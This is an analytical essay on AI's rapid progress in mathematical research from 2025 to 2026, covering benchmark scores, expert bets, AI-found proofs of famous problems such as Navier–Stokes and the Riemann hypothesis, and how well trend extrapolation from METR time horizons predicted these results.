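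Epoch AI later gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem in its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. At that rate, each success would cost up to $10,000, about 50 times OpenAI's figure. The two sets of problems are different, so this is not an estimate of OpenAI's real costs, but it shows how much the cost per success can change when failures are included.

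OpenAI had also not said whether its existing models could have found the same results. Alpöge tried the ten problems on Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and within 24 hours reported solutions to five, including the quantum theorem and the volume problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for announcing its results without such a control. Alpöge had the advantage of already knowing that an AI could solve all ten problems. Even so, his test suggests that existing models could solve some of them before anyone tried. AI can therefore become capable of a result some time before it produces it, and forecasts of the two dates need not agree.

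The claim that nobody had made progress for a decade turned out to be wrong. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without citing them properly. The improved limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space depended on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. Miller called the pattern research misconduct. The key step for the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

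Neither complaint was that the theorems were false. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the group construction "creative and at the same time elementary." The missing history still matters for forecasting, because AI is more likely to solve a problem on which people have recently made progress than one on which everybody is stuck.

### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

In March 2025, four months before olympiad gold, Litt had made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Besiroglu bet that by March 2030 the best models would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025, and Litt bet that they would not. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI had to work autonomously, without detailed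 mathematical guidance, on at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would judge the result.

Litt gave Besiroglu three-to-one odds. Litt would lose three times as much as he could win, so the bet made sense for him only if he put AI's chance below 25%. His later description of the terms set a somewhat higher standard than Besiroglu's, referring to the best few papers of 2025 rather than a typical *Annals* paper.

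Traders on Manifold were more confident in AI than Litt had been, although the known prices all date from after the gold medals.

| Date | Chance that AI meets the terms by March 2030 | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 63% | 190 |
| December 2025 | 56% | 197 |
| April 2026 | 63% | 293 |

By the last of these dates Litt had changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces a February statement in which he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." He said he had revised his expectations slowly over the previous year. The price in April was no higher than in October, even though Litt, who would settle the bet, had said publicly that he expected to lose it. This is not very surprising, because someone can expect to lose while putting the chance of losing at only 60% or so, and traders might have to wait until 2030 to be paid.

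The unit distance disproof came closer to meeting the terms of the bet than any earlier result. Gowers thought it good enough for the *Annals*, and the model had worked autonomously. However, the theorem was in geometry, not number theory, although its methods came from the latter. Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself and not just as a sign of future progress. OpenAI's ten results then suggested that the computing cost of such work could be far below $100,000 a paper, at least for the attempts that succeeded.

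Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three and a half years before the deadline. No journal had yet accepted a paper of the kind the bet described, so his concession reflected his judgement of what the models could do and did not resolve the forecast. The concession is still strong evidence of how far expert opinion had moved, because Litt was the judge and could have waited.

He said he had underestimated how far broad knowledge could make up for human skills the models lacked. After the 2025 olympiad he had listed long-term planning and consistency among the likely obstacles to AI doing mathematical research. Mathematicians need such skills to spend years on a problem, partly because no one person knows every method that might help. The unit distance model could draw on many more methods, and found one in class field theory that most geometers would not have known to look for.

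## September to December 2026: hundreds of results and the Riemann hypothesis

By the time OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August 2026, it had also tried and failed to solve Millennium Prize Problems. On 5 September a newer internal model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and the company published the proof three days later.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the main equation is

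∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so the equations stop describing them at a singularity.

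The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves it. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unlimited space (A) or in a box whose contents repeat in every direction (B). Under C and D, smooth motion can break down in the same two settings even though any outside force is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D, in which a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time while its energy stays finite.

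This solves the problem as posed, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without a force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a proposed proof for that case appeared on 20 November and that Terence Tao described it as readable but incomplete.

The task would be easy if any force were allowed. A mathematician could choose a motion that breaks down, put it into the equation and let *f* be whatever is left over. But when speeds grow without limit, the leftover force usually does too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

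Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already come close. By 2023 they had proved that the Euler equations for a fluid with no viscosity can form a singularity under a rough force. They stacked infinitely many smooth flows into a cascade, and the method failed to meet the official conditions only because the combined force was rough. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. As with several of the August results, AI solved a problem on which people had recently made progress. Córdoba said that ten years earlier nobody believed that the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity.

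### How OpenAI found the proof

OpenAI's staff began work on 1 September, after hearing a false rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample. They had actually solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, with the help of several companies' models. The timing of OpenAI's proof therefore depended on the rumour as well as on what its model could do.

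The company ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. Staff asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force acting on it in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used the coding agent Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

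OpenAI says the ideas that staff passed between groups came from the agents, which makes this an autonomous result. It came less than 14 months after olympiad gold. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the work somewhat differently, noting that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The society called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics and objected that the model was not generally available.

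The Lean check confirms the theorem, but it does not cover the written argument. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof and the written proof do not correspond. An AI that translates an argument into Lean can repair a faulty step or prove the result another way, so readers still have to check the written version.

Much of the first reaction was about credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had rushed out their own results 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work with its models. OpenAI acknowledged that their result on the Euler equations with a force came first. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen their work, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed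 by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

### The October release

On the evening of 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers, again from an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems in 17 fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Outsiders could therefore estimate a success rate, which they could not do after the August announcement.

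| Group of problems | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Some result released | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The model had solved special cases of another 27% of the 372 problems. Google's Aletheia had found new results on only 0.6% of the Erdős problems it tried. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ, but OpenAI's list contained many problems far better known than those Aletheia had solved. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, perhaps for an easier set of problems.

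The Lean figures also vary with the definition. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心, in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), found some Lean code for about six in ten results and a complete formal proof for 42%. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14 more, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for new mathematics.

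Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. A month earlier, the Navier–Stokes proof had taken 10,000 agents. On average, each result took about three hours of the computing behind ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total cost per result was about 11 times higher, at $1,100 to $11,000. Even the upper figure is a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

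The problems came from most areas of mathematics. One result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The new proof relies on two other papers from the same release, so an error in either would affect it.

In computer science, the model proved that any problem a program can solve with very little memory and random choices can also be solved without the random choices. It also found a way to multiply huge numbers slightly faster than a limit that had stood since the 1960s. The improvement is far too small for practical use.

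### A zero-free strip for the zeta function

One October result was direct progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part above 1 is

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*. The function therefore contains information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to other values of *s*, where it sometimes equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. All the others lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

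The zeros matter because each one affects how the primes are spaced. Let *ψ*(*x*) be a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to *x*, in which each power of *p* counts as log *p*. Apart from some small terms,

*ψ*(*x*) = *x* − (the sum of *x*^*ρ*/*ρ* over all the nontrivial zeros *ρ*).

The first term is the smooth growth that mathematicians expect, and each zero adds a wave. If a zero has real part *β*, then *x*^*ρ* has size *x*^*β*, so zeros further to the right make larger waves. When every zero has real part at most *θ*, the total error is about *x*^*θ*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

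Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along the right edge of the strip, and that region narrowed higher up. They could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, so no *θ* below 1 was known to work. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either. These two bands make up a quarter of the strip.

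For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. With *θ* = 7/8, the error in the standard estimate is around 10⁷⁰, so about the first seven of the count's 78 digits are right. Under the Riemann hypothesis, *θ* = 1/2 and the error is around 10⁴⁰, so about the first 37 digits are right.

The proof is 199 pages long. It introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting primes by removing multiples) and combines two existing methods that had not previously worked together. The model also wrote a Lean proof, whose statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the zeta function. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its usual procedure, so the average of three hours does not apply to it. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

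The theorem also applies to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It therefore rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros on the real axis very close to 1. A separate paper in the release excluded these zeros directly, and mathematicians soon began to simplify its proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with Astra and said he claimed no human originality. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who had worked on the Erdős problems, shortened the proof to three pages. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades trying to prove the result, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that seeing the proof was "quite emotional".

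### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, six weeks after the October release, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof came only as Lean code, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge said that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

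Torres draws on a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who writes that most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, whereas Alpöge's work with Claude took months of repeated expert guidance. The proof came 16 months after olympiad gold, but because of that guidance it is a joint result of human and AI work.

In July, Kevin Buzzard had expected long AI proofs to contain plausible filler, but Lean does not accept filler. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

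The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in Alpöge's favour on 21 November and certified the proof as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The checkers worked on that export, so any malicious instructions hidden in the original files could not affect the check.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. The code proves five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the theorems.

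On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten version about 76,000 lines long. It proves the same five theorems in less than 0.5% of the original length, and six checkers accepted it. They also made a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read.

Understanding the argument is taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page draft guide for the zeta function. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements in classical language. It does not yet prove any of the 13 outright and refers to the Lean code for parts of the argument. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the ideas would take years.

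By coincidence, a proof written without AI also appeared on 20 November. Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, which another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

Four Millennium Prize Problems remained open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. In late November, Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP, according to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026).

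OpenAI's October papers included progress on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which relates the number of fractional points on certain curves to the behaviour of an associated function. Each curve has infinitely many related curves called quadratic twists. The model proved the conjecture's full formula for almost all the twists of every curve whose equation has rational coefficients, though without a Lean proof. "Almost all" can leave out infinitely many twists, so the conjecture remains open.

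### How many of the best-known problems AI solved

OpenAI chose the problems in its releases, so its totals do not show how much progress AI had made across mathematics as a whole. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) used a list of the 100 most-discussed open problems, which did not depend on the companies' choices. It reported on 2 December that 32 of them had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year.

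The 32 solutions also exceeded the total for the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which averaged less than one a year. The new pace was at least 70 times that average and 16 times the pace of the record year.

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. This has the advantage that anyone can repeat the count, and as long as most of the mentions predate the solutions, nobody can downgrade a problem after AI has solved it, as Epoch AI's curators had done with their collection.

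But the number of times a problem is mentioned is a poor measure of its importance or difficulty. Thousands of papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because they assume it to prove something else. A problem in a large field gets more mentions than an equally deep one in a small field, and mentions are easier to count when a problem has a distinctive name than when authors describe it in different ways. The ranking also doesn't account for how close people already were to a solution. The 32 solutions therefore show how much of the best-known part of mathematics had changed, but they vary in size as achievements.

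ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is another ranking by importance, based on the judgments of language models. Models from four developers compared problems in pairs, considering factors such as the significance of a solution, the problem's reach across fields and its fame, and a statistical procedure combined the comparisons into a single order. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the 500 problems, or 18%. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not a consensus of experts. It is also not fully independent of djbinder's, since language models learn which problems are famous from the same papers. Still, both rankings suggest that AI was solving many problems that mathematicians had cared about.

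djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which Timothy Gowers had found easier to imagine than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release, 78 out of 372, or 21%. If AI had been relying on lucky searches, its share should have been well above the human one. The famous results of May and July were both counterexamples, but they turned out to be unrepresentative of what followed.

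The list is fixed, so another year at this pace would use up most of the remaining problems. Tao had raised a similar concern on 8 September, writing that AI was mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He accepted that anyone can invent unlimited new problems, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but said that most of these teach nothing.

### How surprised mathematicians were

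Two days after the October release, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short reactions, which it published as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the zero-free strip was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote that he was "stunned" to find that the model had used a favourite trick of his, along with two papers that grew out of it, to solve two problems he considered as far apart as possible.

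Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a Chinese holiday to find many messages containing the same file. He looked at the section on group theory and saw almost all the major open problems in his field. He had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT. Wu had expected this day to come about a year later.

Of the people who reacted, only Wu measured the surprise in time. He wrote after the event, when it is easy to remember having been nearly right, so his account is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. People who were not surprised may also have been less likely to write in. Even so, mathematicians who were working on these problems and had access to strong public models had not expected the results that autumn.

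In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) described how the release affected his family. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for her whole career towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the best known approximations would be intractable. OpenAI's model produced a Lean proof of it. The couple's nine-year-old son told Moshkovitz that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on.

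Moshkovitz had always believed the conjecture, while many of her colleagues doubted it, but the method surprised her. The proof used a strange new code that resembled neither of the two she would have expected, and she still thought there might be a proof using a more natural one. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

Some results gave unexpected answers. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it can, though most people working on the question had expected the opposite. By contrast, hardly anyone had doubted the theorem about randomness and small memory, which a whole community had been trying to prove.

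At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, the new Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, considered this prediction irresponsible, and still did after the October release. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) argues that solving famous problems does not show an ability to invent new concepts. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's roots. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof.

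Klainerman's distinction is a good reason not to read the October results as confirming Tsimerman's whole prediction, most of which concerns later years. But the results are no less surprising as solutions to open problems, the subject of most of the dated forecasts. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the blog's collection, agreed that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. But he thought the era when the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart was ending, and he found that sad.

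## Would extrapolating trends have predicted the interval?

Few of the mathematicians who reacted to the October release had written down a predicted date. The forecasters who had were predicting different events, and the length of the interval between olympiad gold and AI's success on open problems depends on which event counts as that success.

### The measured interval

| Result | Date | Months after olympiad gold | AI's role |
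|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's larger cap set | December 2023 | −19 | Program search |
| AlphaEvolve's sphere arrangement | May 2025 | −2 | Program search |
| Ryu's proof about Nesterov's method | October 2025 | 3 | AI-assisted |
| Erdős problem 728 | January 2026 | 5.5 | Autonomous |
| Unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 10 | Autonomous |
| Jacobian conjecture | July 2026 | 12 | Unclear |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | 13.5 | Autonomous |
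| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 16 | Co-developed |
| A Millennium Prize for either problem | September 2028 at the earliest | at least 38 | – |

The interval is negative if finding a better construction counts as solving an open problem, because program search was improving on the best known answers before any AI reached gold. If only autonomous proofs count, AI solved a neglected problem five and a half months after gold, settled a famous conjecture after ten months and solved a Millennium Prize Problem after thirteen and a half. Google's Aletheia had found new solutions to Erdős problems by 9 December 2025, so the interval to a neglected problem is four and a half months if it ends when a proof is found rather than announced.

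The individual gaps between these results were short, as was the total interval. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected at least 17 years to pass between AI reaching the top of the Putnam contest and solving a famous unsolved problem. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems about five years before solving the famous problem. The actual gap between problem 728, which hardly anyone had worked on, and Navier–Stokes was eight months.

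### Forecasts of FrontierMath scores

Benchmark scores, such as those on FrontierMath, were the most obvious trend to extend. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a forecasting survey by the online publication AI Digest, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. The respondents' median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

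This was a good forecast, but it is weak evidence for extrapolation. The record had been 2% until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and reported about 24%, so forecasters had one sudden jump to work from and no trend line. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before that announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors partly cancelled. OpenAI had also measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave about 19% at most. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that such differences may arise because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing or a different subset of the problems.

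Some bolder forecasts did worse. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had expected a score clearly above 50%, and thought 75% was reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But the models did not master the levels in order, and they could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

A small market did well over two years. In July 2025, the 41 traders on Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put the chance that AI would first reach 80% at 16% for 2025, 41% for 2026 and 26% for 2027. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

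Forecasts of Tier 4, the hardest level, were much less accurate. In autumn 2025 GPT-5 Pro held the record at 13%, or six of 48 problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Fable 5 reached 88%, on a revised set of problems. In May 2026 traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the year's best score would most likely be 60–70%, and gave only a 4% chance to 90% or more. A few months later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which gives the 4% forecast a Brier score of 0.92.

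In summer 2025, 23% of the LEAP panel's experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, meaning that it could solve a typical problem that takes a doctoral student several days. AI reached that level more than four years before that date.

### From a benchmark score to an open problem

Even if a forecaster in July 2025 had known every FrontierMath score up to the end of 2026, predicting when AI would first solve an open problem would still have required a rule for converting scores into research results. Testing such a rule takes several past cases in which both the score and the research result are known, and there were none for proofs of open problems.

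AI solved its first Erdős problems within months of the 13% record on Tier 4. Anyone who guessed, naturally enough, that AI would have to master hard problems with known answers before it could solve open problems would therefore have predicted the first results far too late. Some open problems that people had neglected are easier than the Tier 4 problems, which Epoch AI chose for their difficulty.

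The opposite rule, that AI would solve most open problems once it saturated the benchmark, also fails. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 but only 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem.

Traders seem to have treated the two abilities separately. In Manifold's market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, they bet on whether AI would be able to solve any written mathematics problem that a team of Fields medallists could. In October 2025 they put the probability at 19%, although three months earlier traders had given AI a better than even chance of reaching 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Matching a team of Fields medallists on every problem is a far higher standard than solving one famous problem, so the 19% is not a forecast of the results of 2026. But it suggests that traders expected high benchmark scores long before AI could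 match the best mathematicians.

Epoch AI tried to fill the gap in early 2026 with FrontierMath: Open Problems. In its announcement, *FrontierMath*, it said that AI's Erdős results were difficult to put in context because it was unclear how significant the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. As far as it knew, neither people nor AI had solved any problem in the new collection. A series of scores on open problems could therefore begin only about half a year after olympiad gold, too late to help forecast the first results.

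The same difficulty appeared outside mathematics. Participants in the AI Digest survey predicted most benchmark scores closely, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters needed better data on AI's effects, because benchmark scores were a poor substitute.

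### Extending the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no fixed maximum. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to estimate each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works.

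In the week of the medals, a forecaster had the figures needed to extrapolate. On 14 July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons on its software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR also estimated from other organisations' benchmarks that horizons in mathematics contests, science questions and programming were doubling every two to six months. The figure was about three months for practice versions of the AIME, an American school contest with numerical answers.

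The frontier time horizon in mid-2025 was about 1.5 hours, which is also the average time an IMO contestant has for each problem. A working month is about 167 hours, or 111 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 6.8 times (log₂ 111) to reach a month. At seven months per doubling, this takes 6.8 × 7 ≈ 48 months, until July 2029. At four months per doubling, it takes about 27 months, until October 2027. The same arithmetic gives the number of months from July 2025 for shorter and longer tasks.

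| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 2.4 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 6.8 | 48 | 27 | 20 | 14 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 10.4 | 73 | 42 | 31 | 21 |

Extrapolating trends predicts the interval fairly well for neglected problems but badly for famous ones. If the right expert could have settled a typical early Erdős problem in about a day, the faster doubling times predict an interval of five to ten months, and the first accepted solution came after five and a half. Specialists had spent far more than a working month on the unit distance conjecture, but AI disproved it after ten months, sooner than even a two-month doubling time implies for a month-long task. The horizon would have had to double about every 40 days to reach year-long tasks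 in the 13.5 months before the Navier–Stokes proof.

Wrong doubling times are not the main reason. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months in November 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. A time horizon of 1.5 hours grows to 24 hours in 16 months if it doubles every four months, and to 33 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. A forecaster who extended the faster trend would therefore have been roughly right about software.

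Many people extended the slower trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 about the stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every seven months gives almost exactly that number, while doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

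Specialists made similar errors. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts seemed much too conservative. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had instead lowered his expectations a month after olympiad gold. He had seen a reasonable case for eight-hour horizons by August 2025. When they did not arrive, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but "not much faster".

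### Which assumptions fail for open problems

By November 2026, the best public model had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person a week, and AI had helped prove a conjecture that people had worked on since 1859. The mistake in the calculation is using the time people have spent on an open problem to measure how hard it is for an AI.

METR treats this conversion as something to test. It leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rise by less than a factor of 1.28 each time the task length doubles. Freelance programming jobs gave reason for caution, because the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. As of July 2025, METR had not tested FrontierMath this way but had listed doing so as a future experiment. On First Proof, ChatGPT later answered a question that had taken people four to five months but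 failed on one that had taken two weeks of part-time work, which is a reason to doubt the conversion.

An open problem also has no measured length. When some people fail at a task, METR raises its estimate of how long the task takes. On one set of computer tasks, for example, people succeeded 72% of the time, so METR divided the task times by 0.72. For an open problem the human success rate is zero, and the same division gives an infinite length. A forecaster can only guess how long a solution would have taken people. Even in software, METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more by January 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

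The 50% threshold matters even more. Someone waiting for AI to solve any famous problem is waiting for one success among many attempts, not for a model that succeeds half the time. METR's curve gives a rough idea of the difference. For a task *k* doublings longer than the horizon, the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(*βk*)),

where *β* is about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. With a horizon of 1.5 hours, a month-long task has *k* = 6.8 and a success rate of about 1.7%. If a company tried 4,000 such tasks, it could expect about 66 successes. For year-long tasks the rate is 0.2%, which still gives about eight. On this reading, the AI of July 2025 was already able to solve some problems far beyond its horizon, and nobody had yet tried enough of them.

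Another curve leads to the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that if a task consists of many steps and the AI must get every one right, the AI's success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. The chance of success is 2^(−*t*/*h*) for a task of length *t* and a horizon of *h*. Both curves give 50% at the horizon. But for a month-long task, Ord's gives 2^(−111), or about 4 in 10³⁴, and no practical number of attempts would be enough. METR had too few long tasks to show which curve was right for tasks that long, so extrapolation could support predicting either immediate success or no success for years.

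Neither curve distinguishes between trying many problems and retrying one. METR found that a model with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the same is true of open problems, a company gains more from trying thousands of different problems than from retrying one that its model cannot solve.

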